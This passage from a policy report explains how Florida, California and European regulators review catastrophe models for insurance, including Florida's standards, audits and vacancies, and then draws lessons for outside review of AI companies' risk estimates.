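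Florida's legislature created the Commission in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, as a panel of experts to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" over new methods such as computer models. The Commission adopted its first standards for models in June 1996 and accepted AIR's model under them, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). The Commission revised the standards every year until 2009 and now revises them in odd-numbered years. It has also had standards for flood models since 2017.

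By law, the Commission has twelve unpaid members. Four run or represent state bodies: the insurance consumer advocate, the director of emergency management, and the heads of the catastrophe fund and of Citizens, the state-created insurer. Two are actuaries, one from the insurance regulator and one from the fund's advisory council. The governor appoints a structural engineer. The state's chief financial officer appoints the other five: an actuary employed by a large home insurer, and professors of insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology.

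The Professional Team, a group of outside specialists under contract to the state, does much of the detailed work. In November 2025 it had 11 members, with at least two each in meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing.

### One review from submission to vote

The Commission adopted its current hurricane standards on 28 October 2025, and the first reviews under them are now beginning.

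| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | Deadline for submissions |
| January 2027 | Commission lists deficiencies and issues |
| January to April 2027 | Professional Team audits each model at the vendor's offices |
| April to May 2027 | Second audit, if necessary |
| May to July 2027 | Closed session, then public votes |
| 1 November 2029 | Acceptance expires |

In its submission, a vendor must explain how the model meets each of 38 standards, answer set questions about its methods, and fill in forms with the model's results. Specialists in each field sign certificates stating that the model complies and that nobody has biased their opinion. The vendor must also name any outside peer reviewers, describe its relationship with them, and disclose whether its loss estimates have ever been challenged in court or by a government authority.

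At the January meeting, the Commission separates deficiencies from issues. A deficiency is missing, unclear or contradictory documentation, and a vendor that fails to correct one in time has to wait for the next revision of the standards. An issue concerns how the model works or whether its theory is sound, and the vendor addresses it during the audit and again before the vote. The Commission cannot make one vendor publish more about an issue than its competitors do. If it wants public documentation, it has to add the question to the standards for all vendors.

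During the audit, the Professional Team examines data, computer code and insurance claims, and watches the model run in real time. This prevents a vendor from recalibrating the model just to produce attractive results for the review. The team can comment on the vendor's proposed corrections but may not tell the vendor how to fix a fault. A vendor that can't fix a fault during the visit has seven days to request a second audit. A vendor that disagrees with the team can withdraw or take its case to the Commission.

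The team's members verify information and report whether they think the model meets each standard. Under the rules, they are not responsible for judging whether a model or any part of it is appropriate. The Commission's members make that judgement.

Before voting, the Commission meets in private to see material that the vendor considers a trade secret, such as how much particular storm protections reduce damage. The vendor leaves out anything that a contract with another company forbids it to show. Staff clear the room of outsiders and their belongings, and the vendor collects everyone's notes at the end. The state keeps a recording but makes no transcript, and members may not vote in this session.

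The meeting then opens to the public, and the vendor presents evidence for each standard. The standards fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer. Members vote by roll call at least once on each group, and any member can ask for a separate vote on a single standard. Members present must vote unless they stand to gain or lose money directly. A model must meet every standard to pass the review. Seven members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so four votes can be enough to accept a model.

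A successful vendor receives a letter naming the exact model version the Commission accepted. The letter covers only residential insurance rates in Florida. Insurers can keep using the model in rate filings for 120 days after the acceptance expires, which for this round means until 1 March 2030.

A vendor whose model is rejected has 30 days to appeal, and the Commission must meet within 60 days of receiving the appeal. The appeal goes to the same members who rejected the model, so it is mainly a chance to present new evidence. The members first vote on whether to reconsider, and they may reopen other standards if the new evidence casts doubt on them. Their second decision is final, and a vendor rejected again must wait for the next set of standards.

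### What the standards test

The 2025 revision added three standards and made significant changes to 31 of the other 35. Two of the new standards concern artificial intelligence. One requires vendors to document their policy on using AI in the model, how they trained the AI and how they measured its effectiveness, but it sets no minimum level of performance. The other covers AI tools for writing software.

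In one of the most direct tests, the vendor compares the model's loss estimates with claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens, for hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, and for Helene and Milton where data exist. It breaks the results down by features such as county, type of construction and type of cover. The standard requires estimates to be unbiased but sets no maximum error. Vendors may have used the same claims to build their models.

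Vendors also compare their simulated storms with the historical record. Florida had 75 hurricane landfalls in the 125 years from 1900 to 2024, an average of 0.6 a year. On the Commission's form, vendors report how often their model produces a year with no landfalls, one, two and so on. The last column below shows what a model would produce if it assumed that hurricanes strike independently at a constant rate.

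| Landfalls in a year | Years in the record | Years expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 68.6 |
| 1 | 31 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.3 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 2.9 |

The record has more quiet years and more very busy ones than a constant hurricane rate would produce on average, as it would if hurricanes came in clusters. But with a constant rate, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 11% of the time, so a standard chi-square test would not reject that rate. A vendor that assumes clustering and one that doesn't could therefore both show a reasonable fit. The Florida Commission warns that this test may not be rigorous enough, and it also asks for graphs and other comparisons.

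The record is even less decisive about the worst storms. It now contains three Category 5 landfalls in Florida, in 1935, 1992 and 2018. A model that averaged 1.5 such landfalls over the same period would still produce three or more about 19% of the time, and one that averaged six would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time. Two models could therefore differ fourfold on how often Category 5 hurricanes strike Florida without either clearly conflicting with the record.

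Two other standards concern how a model's inputs affect its results. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input changes the losses. Uncertainty analysis measures how much less the losses would vary if the vendor knew an input exactly. Suppose the losses from a set of storms have a variance of 100, but an average variance of 60 among storms with the same central pressure. Central pressure then accounts for 40% of the uncertainty. The two analyses may rank inputs differently, because an input with a narrow plausible range can strongly affect losses but add little uncertainty.

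To make the analyses consistent, the Commission supplies 300 imaginary hurricanes, 100 each in Categories 1, 3 and 5. All move due west across southern Florida, with different combinations of pressure, size, forward speed and other features of the wind. The vendor calculates losses for identical $100,000 masonry houses at 682 points on a grid. Varying all the inputs together can reveal interactions that changing one at a time would miss, such as a large storm doing much more damage if it also moves slowly.

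This form could also help show which part of the calculation makes models disagree, which Heitfield's data could not. If two vendors run the same 300 storms over the same houses, their results can't differ because of how often the storms occur or where they go, so any gap must come mainly from how they calculate wind and damage. The comparison would still be imperfect, because vendors may substitute some of their own wind settings. Vendors that haven't changed their wind calculations also don't have to submit the form in this round, but every vendor will have to under the 2027 standards.

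The standard on logical relationships checks whether loss estimates change in the right direction. A stronger house may not have a higher expected loss than a weaker one in the same place, and losses must fall as the deductible rises. Estimates should generally be lower inland than on the coast, and lower in northern Florida than in the south. Vendors test this with invented houses, including a weak wooden one built in 1980 and a strong one built in 2007 with metal straps holding down the roof. The standard doesn't catch errors in the size of these differences, so two models can both comply even if one gives the strong house a 20% lower loss and the other gives it a 70% lower loss.

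Besides the ZIP-code form that Heitfield used, every vendor completes a form that applies the model to the catastrophe fund's data on insured homes and reports the lowest, highest and average loss in each county. Vendors must also show how much each change since the last accepted version has altered the model's loss estimates, so that a reviewer can see whether a rise came from new storm data, new damage functions or something else.

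### Tracking changes after acceptance

A vendor that finds a difference between the accepted model and the one its clients use must tell the Commission without delay. The consequences depend on how much the difference affects losses.

| Type | Largest effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | None in any ZIP code or at any return period | The vendor documents the difference |
| II | 1% in a ZIP code, with no change in the first three digits of any return-period loss | The vendor has 14 days to correct it, or the model is suspended until it does |
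| III | Anything larger | Immediate suspension, and loss of acceptance if the correction takes more than 60 days |

Vendors can make minor updates between reviews if they certify that the updates don't affect Florida losses. The chair checks these updates with a few members of the Professional Team. Moody's, which now owns RMS, asked the Commission on 20 June 2025 to consider an update to its software platform, and the Commission replied six days later (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025).

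The limit on unreported differences is much smaller than the differences between accepted models. Heitfield's figures showed that one accepted model could put the expected annual loss on a house at $900 and another at $1,700. If the first vendor discovered that its clients' version gave $912 for houses in that ZIP code, the Commission would suspend the model, but it would do nothing about the $800 gap between the two vendors. The strict limit is still useful because a review does little good if insurers run a different model from the one that passed.

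### What acceptance means

Under Florida law, the Florida Commission decides whether models are "accurate or reliable", but the law defines neither word. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts". It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time someone runs it, with no inherent or known bias.

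The definition of accuracy is partly circular, since the first standard requires a model to produce accurate and reliable loss estimates. In practice, the other standards have to define accuracy by requiring a vendor to use defensible data and methods, reproduce past losses reasonably well and avoid illogical results. These are sensible minimum requirements, but several quite different models can meet them.

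The Commission also reviews each model independently of the others. Members of the Professional Team may not discuss other models while auditing one. If two vendors' estimates for the same ZIP code differ by a factor of two, neither vendor has to explain the difference, provided each can justify its own figure. The legislature wanted the Commission to resolve conflicts among actuaries, and it does settle whether an insurer may use a particular model, but not which of two accepted models is more accurate.

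This separation makes sense because comparing models in detail could expose one vendor's secrets to another, and the Commission's principles forbid it to restrict competition or discourage innovation. Treating distance from the average as a fault would also push vendors to copy one another. But the Commission could publish a comparison of accepted models without making agreement a condition of acceptance.

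People can easily mistake meeting the standards for being right. In its acceptance letter, the Commission calls the model "sufficiently accurate and reliable", and vendors advertise the result. When Karen Clark & Company and Cotality became the first to meet the Commission's latest standards at the time, they said their modelling would help insurers and reinsurers with pricing, underwriting and managing risk, according to Insurance Journal. The Commission had accepted the models only for residential rates in Florida. Someone who relied on that acceptance when buying reinsurance or insuring offices would be using the model for a purpose the Commission had not approved.

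The same misunderstanding could arise with AI. The two invented assessors who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 9.9% could both document their reasoning, use suitable experts and avoid contradictions. A Florida-style review might accept both estimates. A developer could then truthfully say that its 0.1% estimate had passed an official review, even though the reviewers had not found it more likely to be right than the 9.9% estimate.

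### What the reviews have achieved

Published audit reports give some evidence of what the reviews find. In April 2023, 34 people from RMS met five members of the Professional Team over four days. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2023) lists five deficiencies and 21 editorial corrections. None of these was an error in the model's calculations. The deficiencies included missing details of an engineer's licence and an omitted policy count, and many of the corrections concerned page references, broken links and undefined acronyms.

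The team asked more searching questions before the visit. It asked why a change in RMS's damage functions had lowered losses in much of the state but raised them in only one county, Flagler, and why losses had fallen in Franklin County but risen in neighbouring Gulf County. Odd local results like these can reveal a coding mistake. The public report says that the team discussed the reasons and marked the standard as verified, but it does not give the reasons, so outsiders can't judge them.

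The list of corrections may understate the review's value, because vendors may also fix errors before the review without anyone outside the company seeing them. A vendor that expects specialists to inspect its code has a strong incentive to find mistakes first, and the Commission encourages vendors to audit themselves before the visit. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, since measuring it would require knowing how many errors vendors would have left in their models without a review.

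The number of refusals would also be informative, but the Commission's summary lists only acceptances. By November 2025 it listed 100, counting each organisation once for every set of standards its model had met. Applied Research Associates appears for every set from 1999 to 2021 but not for 2023, and the list does not show whether its model failed or the company withdrew or never applied. Even a full count of refusals would miss models that vendors corrected before a vote or withdrew to avoid refusal, as RMS did with its five-year model in 2007.

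The clearest benefit of Florida's review is the data it makes public. Once the Commission accepts a model, it publishes the final submission on its website, including average losses by ZIP code for standard houses. Heitfield's study relied on those figures to compare the models, and it found a disagreement that the Commission's own procedure does not address. An insurer that licensed all seven models could have made a similar comparison privately, but an independent economist could not have done so without the published data.

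It is much less clear whether the reviews have narrowed that disagreement. Heitfield found a small fall between 2019 and 2021, but it covers a single round of updates and can't be credited to the Commission. Establishing a trend would require a longer series of the same figures. The submissions should make that possible for recent years, although changes in the standard houses and in the list of accepted models would complicate it.

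A comparison with other states would be difficult too. In *Florida's State Wind Pools*, Medders and Nicholson (2017) described Florida as the only state that required insurers to use catastrophe models to price home insurance, which they thought put it ahead of other states in basing prices on future risk. But vendors often sell one hurricane model for several states, so a correction made for Florida may improve estimates elsewhere. A state without a similar commission would then be a poor test of what happens without review.

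### Secrecy

Critics of private models object that the public can't check how they work. Florida's process reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a vendor may keep secret its comparison with Citizens' claims and its detailed results on storm protection and logical relationships. Keeping the Citizens comparison secret is particularly awkward because Citizens is a public body and its claims are one of the most direct tests of a model. The vendor must still publish similar comparisons with other insurers' claims.

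The vendor also decides which information to label a trade secret and may remove it from the public audit report. If the Professional Team disagrees, staff seal the disputed material in an envelope and open it at the closed session, where the Commission can see it but the public can't.

The Commission argues that it would learn less if its whole review were public. Vendors refused to reveal trade secrets at public meetings because competitors could attend or read the transcript, but they agreed to do so in private. A 2005 law allowed members to examine secret material themselves, and a 2010 law required a recording of every closed session. Members may also visit the vendor during an audit. The Commission's argument is a persuasive reason to let reviewers see secrets in private, but a weaker reason to withhold the explanation of an odd county result, which a vendor could often summarise without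 revealing its method.

### Industry influence

Another criticism is that the insurance industry shapes the science on which reviewers depend. *Experts, regulatory capture, and the "governor's dilemma"* (Weinkle, 2020) argues that insurers direct, fund and validate much of the research used to estimate hurricane risk, including work by scientists who appear to be independent. This puts the industry's interests first and may narrow the public debate about disasters to the price of insurance. Such influence is a broader form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

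The "governor's dilemma" in Weinkle's title is that regulators lose control over how society understands the risk if they leave research to the industry, but may hold back the knowledge they need if they control that research more tightly.

Parts of the Florida process fit this description. Vendors and insurers may take part in the committee meetings that draft the standards. One seat on the Commission belongs to an insurer's employee and another to the head of Citizens, which needs hurricane models to set rates. The rules treat general conflicts of interest as unavoidable among people with the necessary expertise, and bar a member from voting only when the member, or a relative or business associate, could gain or lose directly.

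Other rules limit private influence. Vendors may not contact Commission members or the Professional Team directly outside the review visits. Members may discuss Commission business with one another only at meetings that follow the open-meetings law. Every vote is public, and the consumer advocate has a seat on the Commission. In 2007 the reviewers questioned RMS's five-year forecast even though many insurers had welcomed the higher losses it projected, which is evidence that the Commission does not simply approve whatever the industry wants.

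These safeguards do not fully answer Weinkle, whose argument is about the research itself. If insurers pay for most of the studies behind every model, an honest reviewer could find that each model follows the current science and still not notice what researchers have neglected. Florida's publicly owned model gives the state some expertise of its own, but its developers still draw on the same scientific literature.

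Elected officials, like the industry, have an interest in the estimates, because they answer to voters who pay premiums. One of those officials appoints five of the Commission's members. Medders and Nicholson write that Florida's legislators and regulators have repeatedly held down insurance prices, moving costs to other policyholders and to future ones. A captured Commission might therefore favour estimates that are too low as easily as ones that are too high. RMS was among the sponsors of Medders and Nicholson's project. That does not make their analysis wrong, but it is an example of the funding links that concern Weinkle.

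### Five empty seats

In January 2025 the Commission's chair was a professor of statistics and its vice chair was an insurance company's actuary (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, *Commission Members*, 2025). By 22 May both had left, and the Commission listed five vacancies, for the industry actuary and the experts in statistics, meteorology, computer system design and insurance finance (Florida Commission, 2025). The chief financial officer fills these five seats, and the members' terms end when that officer's does, so a change of officer can empty all five at once.

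The seats were still empty in November 2025, just after the Commission had adopted the new standards. It had revised all six meteorological standards and half of the statistical ones without a meteorologist or a statistician among its members. The structural engineer was acting chair, and the Commission's *Agenda* (2026) for a meeting on 6 January still listed the engineer in that position. All five seats remained vacant on 25 August 2026 (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2026).

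The Professional Team still has three meteorologists and two statisticians, so the Commission can still draw on expertise in both fields. But team members can't vote, and under the rules the Commission judges whether a model is appropriate. Without the five experts on the Commission, its members have to rely more heavily on the people whose work they are supposed to weigh. A vendor could justify its storm frequencies poorly, and no voting member would have the specialist training to recognise it.

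Because of the vacancies, the Commission also cannot vote unless all seven remaining members attend, in person or remotely. Its quorum is seven of the twelve seats, even when some are empty. Unless the chief financial officer fills some of the five vacancies, one absence could delay the decisions on hurricane models that the Commission has scheduled for May to July 2027.

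## Other ways of reviewing catastrophe models

Florida's review needs a panel of appointed experts, a team of paid specialists and a vendor willing to open its offices to them. California assigns the review to a single official. European and British regulators leave most of it to the insurers that use the models. Florida also pays for its own model to compare with private ones.

### California's confidential review

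California was the last American state to let insurers base home insurance rates on forward-looking catastrophe models instead of past losses, according to LAist. The change, made in December 2024, concerned wildfire. It created a secrecy problem because Proposition 103, a 1988 ballot measure, makes public whatever an insurer submits to justify a rate. To solve this, the state chose to review the model separately, before any insurer asks for a rate based on it.

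The review ends in a "pre-application required information determination", a list of what an insurer must disclose about the model when it applies for a rate. The California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure* puts an official called the Model Advisor in charge. Anyone may petition to start or join a review. Participants must declare any commercial interest and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They can then demand documents and testimony from the vendor, bring their own experts and cross-examine other people's. A vendor may decline to take part but must still respond to a subpoena. The Model Advisor normally has 90 business days from the confidentiality order to close the record, and 15 more to issue the determination, which lasts four years.

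In principle, outsiders have more power in California than in Florida, where the public must leave the room before the Commission discusses trade secrets. A consumer group in California can question a vendor about its trade secrets, as long as the group keeps them confidential.

The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) covers much the same topics as Florida's six groups of standards: general matters, hazard, statistics, vulnerability, actuarial methods and computing. It adds a section on how the insurer uses the model. Vendors fill in forms on the number of fires their model simulates, the amount of land burned, the average loss in each area and whether losses change in the right direction. The checklist specifies a state record of fires from 1970 to 2020 for comparisons with history.

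California's testing is less independent than Florida's, where specialists watch the model run at the vendor's offices. According to the California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025), the vendor runs the test cases and hands over the output. The Department also replaced its preliminary test cases with final ones in December 2025, four months after finishing its first three reviews, so later models face a somewhat different test.

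| Wildfire model | Review began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk 4.0.0 | 20 February 2025 | Determination on 24 July 2025 |
| Moody's 2.0 | 21 February 2025 | Determination in August 2025 |
| Karen Clark & Company 3.0 | 27 February 2025 | Determination on 31 July 2025 |
| Cotality 22.1 | 3 March 2025 | Ended on 30 May 2025 without a determination |
| Cotality 25.1 | 5 January 2026 | Still under way in April 2026 |

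Verisk's review took 154 days and 13 meetings, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). Karen Clark & Company's review also took 154 days, with 10 meetings. Both were a little faster than reviews in Florida, where vendors in the current round will wait at least six months between the submission deadline and the vote.

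The Model Advisor stopped the review of Cotality's older model, released in 2022, soon after reaching the hazard component. The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) cites the requirement to use the best available science, including science on measures that reduce fire risk, but does not identify what the model lacked. Cotality returned with a newer version, and Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (August 2026) reported another attempt. The refusal is evidence that the Model Advisor does not pass every model, though outsiders cannot judge whether it was justified.

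In California, an insurer may still use a model that fails review, but it must publish any information about the model that the commissioner requires, with no agreed list of what that includes. An insurer that chooses a model nobody has reviewed must file the whole checklist with its rate application. A model that fails in Florida cannot be used in rate filings for that round, while in California the vendor mainly loses some control over what becomes public.

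### The dispute over access

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog opposed the procedure from the start. It argued in testimony that separating out information to keep it secret violates Proposition 103, and cited a 2004 state supreme court ruling that the disclosure requirement has no exceptions (Consumer Watchdog, 2024). The regulation avoids this requirement by treating material as unsubmitted until an insurer applies for a rate. In the Cotality letter, the Model Advisor, who works in the commissioner's department, wrote that no information about the model had been "provided to the Commissioner".

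Consumer Watchdog also objected that the regulation set no uniform standards and did not require anyone to approve a model. The checklist, published in January 2025, partly addresses the first objection. The second is harder to settle because the regulation describes the procedure as a way to decide what insurers must disclose, but the Department told Verisk and Karen Clark & Company in its letters that the listed information "establishes the model meets applicable regulatory standards". Nate Wittasek, a fire engineer, points out in *The First PRID* that a determination does not approve any rate and that an insurer still has to justify its own use of the model. People could easily read more into a determination than that, as they do with acceptance in Florida.

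The most practical complaint in Consumer Watchdog's *Broken Promise* is that vendors do not have to give regulators or the public access to the models themselves. In its disclosure document, now on the Department's website, Moody's explains that its model covers 100,000 simulated years, that fires spread across a grid of 250-metre squares, and that it treated small urban parks as unable to burn. A fire scientist could use the document to dispute the assumption about parks, but would have to change the model and run it again to calculate whether that assumption alters a premium by $5 or $500.

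The document also shows a gap in how California tracks model changes. A determination lapses if the vendor "substantively" changes the model, but the regulation does not define that word. Moody's uses its own threshold for a significant change in losses and marks smaller updates by changing the third digit of the version number. Florida sets the threshold itself, at a 1% change in any ZIP code.

Taking part is expensive too. Consumer Watchdog joined the Verisk review and asked to recover its costs. In a ruling on *Consumer Watchdog's Petition to Participate and Notice of Intent to Seek Compensation* (2025), the Model Advisor said that participants can apply for compensation only after the commissioner has decided a rate application that relies on the determination. The insurer then pays any award and may recover it from the vendor, but not from policyholders. Wittasek imagines a group that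 has spent $200,000 on lawyers' time and might wait 18 months or two years to get the money back, or never get it.

According to Wittasek, researchers from Stanford and an economist from the RAND research institute also joined the Verisk review. In the Karen Clark & Company review, the Model Advisor admitted two outside organisations, but both withdrew, according to the California Department of Insurance. The public notice gives no reason. The vendor and the Model Advisor finished that review alone, so the right to cross-examine was of little value there.

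The promised disclosure depends on what happens when an insurer files. Mercury was reportedly the first to use Verisk's model, in an application for a 6.9% rate increase (Insurance Journal, *Mercury Seeks 6.9% Rate Increase Based on New Cat Modeling Regulation*, 2025). An increase of 7% would have triggered a longer public review (E&E News, *As insurers leave California, one vows to cover additional risky homes*). At the end of October, Torres wrote that the public still had not seen the methods behind any of the three reviewed models (*Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models*, 2025). If so, disclosure was slower in practice than the regulation suggests. The Department has since approved Mercury's filing.

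To use a model, insurers must commit to selling more policies in areas prone to wildfire. According to *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (Balber, 2026), ten companies had sought $571m in rate increases under the new rules by September 2026 and had added about 12,000 policies. Balber, who runs Consumer Watchdog, presents this as a bad bargain. The figures don't show whether the models overestimate losses, since rates based on past claims may have been too low, as they were in Florida before Hurricane Andrew.

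The procedure may not last in its current form. *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Jane Kim, who claimed victory in November's election for insurance commissioner, plans to review the reforms. Kim has also proposed a compulsory public scheme to insure existing homes against wildfire, with premiums based partly on each home's risk. The state would then need a wildfire model to set its own premiums, as well as a way to check the models private insurers use.

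### Making insurers answer for their models

Under Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, each insurer must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. It can calculate that amount with a standard formula or with an internal model, which its national supervisor must approve. Insurers commonly feed a vendor's catastrophe model into their internal one. No public body accepts the vendor's model on behalf of all insurers. Under the Solvency II directive of 2009, an insurer that buys a model from someone else must still pass all the tests for internal models. Britain kept this approach after leaving the EU.

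The insurer has to compare the model's results with experience, test how much they depend on the main assumptions, check the data and record the model's weaknesses. These reviewers must be independent of the people who built or run the model. Because a few years without a major loss provide little evidence about a 1-in-200-year loss, supervisors also expect the insurer to explain why its assumptions are reasonable.

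Insurers call the result their "own view of risk". Suppose a vendor's flood model leaves out blocked drains, and an insurer's claims data suggest that these add 15% to losses in cities. A European insurer would have to justify ignoring the omission. A Florida insurer would have to use an accepted hurricane model unchanged, even if it knew of a comparable fault. Florida's rule makes filings easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but discourages insurers from acting on what they learn.

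Solvency II also guards against manipulation through its use test, which requires an insurer to show that it relies on its internal model in running the business, including when it decides how much risk to take. This makes it harder to use an optimistic model for the regulator and a pessimistic one for customers, but it does not stop an insurer from choosing a convenient model for both.

A supervisor also has more choices than the Florida Commission, which can only vote yes or no. If an approved model stops meeting the requirements, the insurer must produce a plan to fix it or show that the fault is immaterial. If the fix fails, the supervisor can make the insurer return to the standard formula. Since the end of 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has also been able to approve a model with known limitations and require extra capital to cover them. Holding that capital is expensive,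 which gives the insurer a reason to improve the model.

The weakness of this design is that insurers have to vouch for a model they can only partly inspect. Clark and colleagues' complaint about trade secrets applies here, because an insurer's validators see only what the vendor's licence allows. If 50 insurers license the same model, they may carry out 50 validations from the same documents. The public sees very little of these validations.

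Insurers have a strong reason to validate their models carefully, since an insurer that badly underestimates its losses may fail. An AI developer has less to lose from a low estimate, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Developers required to validate their own estimates would therefore need stronger supervision than insurers do.

### Approval costs and the number of models

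Each model needs its own validation, so every model an insurer adds raises its costs. If validation costs £500,000 per model, a second model costs an insurer with £5bn of premiums 0.01% of its premium income. For an insurer with £50m of premiums, it costs 1%, which could be a large part of its profit. The smaller insurer will probably use one model, and may well choose one its supervisor has already seen elsewhere.

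Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer argue in *A simulation of the insurance industry* that Solvency II has had this effect across the market. They write that requiring certified models has left only a few firms supplying them, so one firm's error can hurt many insurers at once. In their simulation, insurers defaulted more often and earned lower profits when the industry relied on too few models. Reinsurance reduced the problem but did not remove it. The simulation is good evidence that relying on few models is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that approval costs are why there are so few, because the researchers set the number of models themselves. Catastrophe models are expensive to build, and there were already few vendors before Solvency II.

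California's rules create a similar incentive. An insurer that wanted to support its rates with a second, unreviewed model would have to file the complete checklist for it. Wittasek expects vendors to prepare a standing file for every version they submit, with an explanation of what has changed, validation results and worksheets for insurers. A large vendor can spread that cost over many clients, but a university group or a new company with a different approach may decide not to enter the market. A regulator could help by paying for the review of a model unlike those already in use.

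### What an actuary has to know

American actuaries have professional duties when they use a catastrophe model, whichever state they work in. In 2000 the profession's Actuarial Standards Board adopted a standard for using models outside the actuary's expertise. It required actuaries to decide how far to rely on experts, gain a basic understanding of the model, consider whether it suited the purpose, find out whether appropriate validation had taken place, and use the inputs and results properly. It did not require them to judge the wind calculations themselves, which few actuaries can do. The board has since rewritten it as a standard on catastrophe modelling and added another that covers models of all kinds.

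The original standard required actuaries to consider any known and important disagreement among experts when deciding how far to rely on them. Without knowing any meteorology, an actuary could find out, for example, that two of the scientists behind RMS's five-year hurricane forecast no longer supported it.

This kind of check is inexpensive and makes a named person responsible. The profession can discipline an actuary who ignores the standard, but it has no power over the model or its vendor. "Basic understanding" is also a modest requirement. An actuary may cite Florida's acceptance as evidence of validation, and the Florida Commission itself relies partly on certificates signed by the vendor's own specialists. Each check is reasonable, but someone counting them might overestimate how many independent tests the model has passed.

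### A model the state owns

Besides its Commission, Florida has a public model as a safeguard. The state's insurance regulator funds this model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, and a team led by Florida International University builds and runs it. State law requires insurers to supply claims and policy data for it on request. The Commission reviews it by the same standards it applies to private models, and first accepted it in 2007.

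The regulator uses the public model to check the rates that insurers propose. Insurers may also use it for their own filings, and they can see its assumptions and detailed results for a fee that covers the cost of access. The legislature also made the model a minimum benchmark for the wind portion of rates at Citizens, which protected private insurers from being undercut by a public competitor that charged too little for hurricanes.

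A benchmark can show that a private estimate is unusual, but not that it is wrong. If accepted models' estimates for a ZIP code follow a normal distribution with the average spread that Heitfield found, about half of all pairs of models will differ by at least 30% of the mean, and one pair in 20 will differ by at least about 86%. A regulator that rejected every filing 30% above the public model would therefore reject many sound ones. The regulator can reasonably ask the vendor to explain the gap. The Florida Commission reviews each model separately and does not ask for such explanations.

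The public model's main advantage is that its owner can alter it. If a vendor attributes a high estimate to faster winds over land, the university team can put faster winds into the public model and see how much of the gap between the two estimates disappears. The public model still shares any errors in the storm data that private vendors use, and a state that wants low premiums may be tempted to push for lower estimates from a model it pays for. Review by the Commission gives some protection against this pressure, though elected officials choose several of its members.

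A 2025 California law, SB 429, created a grant for a consortium of universities to build a public wildfire model. The California Department of Insurance's *The California Public Wildfire Model* describes it as the first of its kind in the country. The Department invited universities to apply in March 2026, with responses due in June, and expected to award the grant in October. It hopes the model will inform actuarial analysis, help regulators oversee insurers, and show homeowners and emergency planners the value of fire protection. The Department has not said that it will compare private models with the public one when it reviews rates, though that use would do most to address Consumer Watchdog's complaint.

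### Sharing expertise between states

Most states have neither a commission nor a model of their own. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators work together, set up a Catastrophe Modeling Center of Excellence to help these states. The center helps state officials obtain and understand vendors' technical documents, trains them in how the models work, and does research with several models. California's checklist takes some of its definitions from the association's material, including the description of an event set.

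The center advises states on models and leaves approval to them. No single national body can therefore exclude a model everywhere, and small states do not have to hire their own meteorologists, engineers and programmers. But advice is only useful to a regulator with the authority and staff to act on it. If every state relies on the same advisers, they may all miss the same fault.

### What each design is good for

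| | California's review | Solvency rules | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | One official, with consultants if needed | The insurer, then its supervisor | The regulator, using the university's model |
| Who sees the private model's workings | Participants under a nondisclosure agreement, and later the public in part | The insurer and supervisor, as far as the vendor allows | Nobody new, but the public model is open to its users |
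| If a model fails | Insurers can use it with fuller public disclosure | Repairs, extra capital or the standard formula | The regulator questions or rejects the rate |
| Who bears the main cost | The Department, the vendor and participants | Each insurer, for each model | The state, every year |

California's procedure is most useful where critics can't examine a vendor's secrets, provided someone pays them to take part. Solvency rules deal better with insurers that accept a vendor's results without thinking, or use one model for the regulator and another for themselves. Neither lets an outsider change an assumption and measure the effect, which requires a model that the state controls.

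Regulators can combine these designs, as Florida does with its commission and public model. Suppose California's universities finish their wildfire model, and a private vendor's estimate for a town is twice as high as theirs. The Model Advisor could ask both teams to run the same fires over the same houses, much as Florida does with its 300 imaginary hurricanes. It could then question the vendor about the part of the model that produced the difference instead of working through the whole checklist again.

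## Designing a review of AI risk estimates

When an AI company says that a new model is safe enough to release, outsiders can check what the model can do, whether the company followed its own procedures, and whether its estimate of the risk is reasonable. By the end of 2026, governments and companies had arranged many outside checks of capabilities and procedures, but far fewer of risk estimates.

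### Who checks what

The European Union's code of practice most explicitly requires risk estimates. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to model each serious risk and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a label such as "moderate". The company sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, normally without redactions, and updates it at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the public gets a summary.

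The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, but it does not require them to check the company's estimate. The AI Office receives the estimate, so it could check it. However, the estimate may have little influence on the company's decision, because the company must define its risk tiers by what models can do, and including risk estimates in them is optional.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, mainly regulates procedures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk. The state can fine them up to $1m per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company could follow its framework fully and still produce a poor risk estimate.

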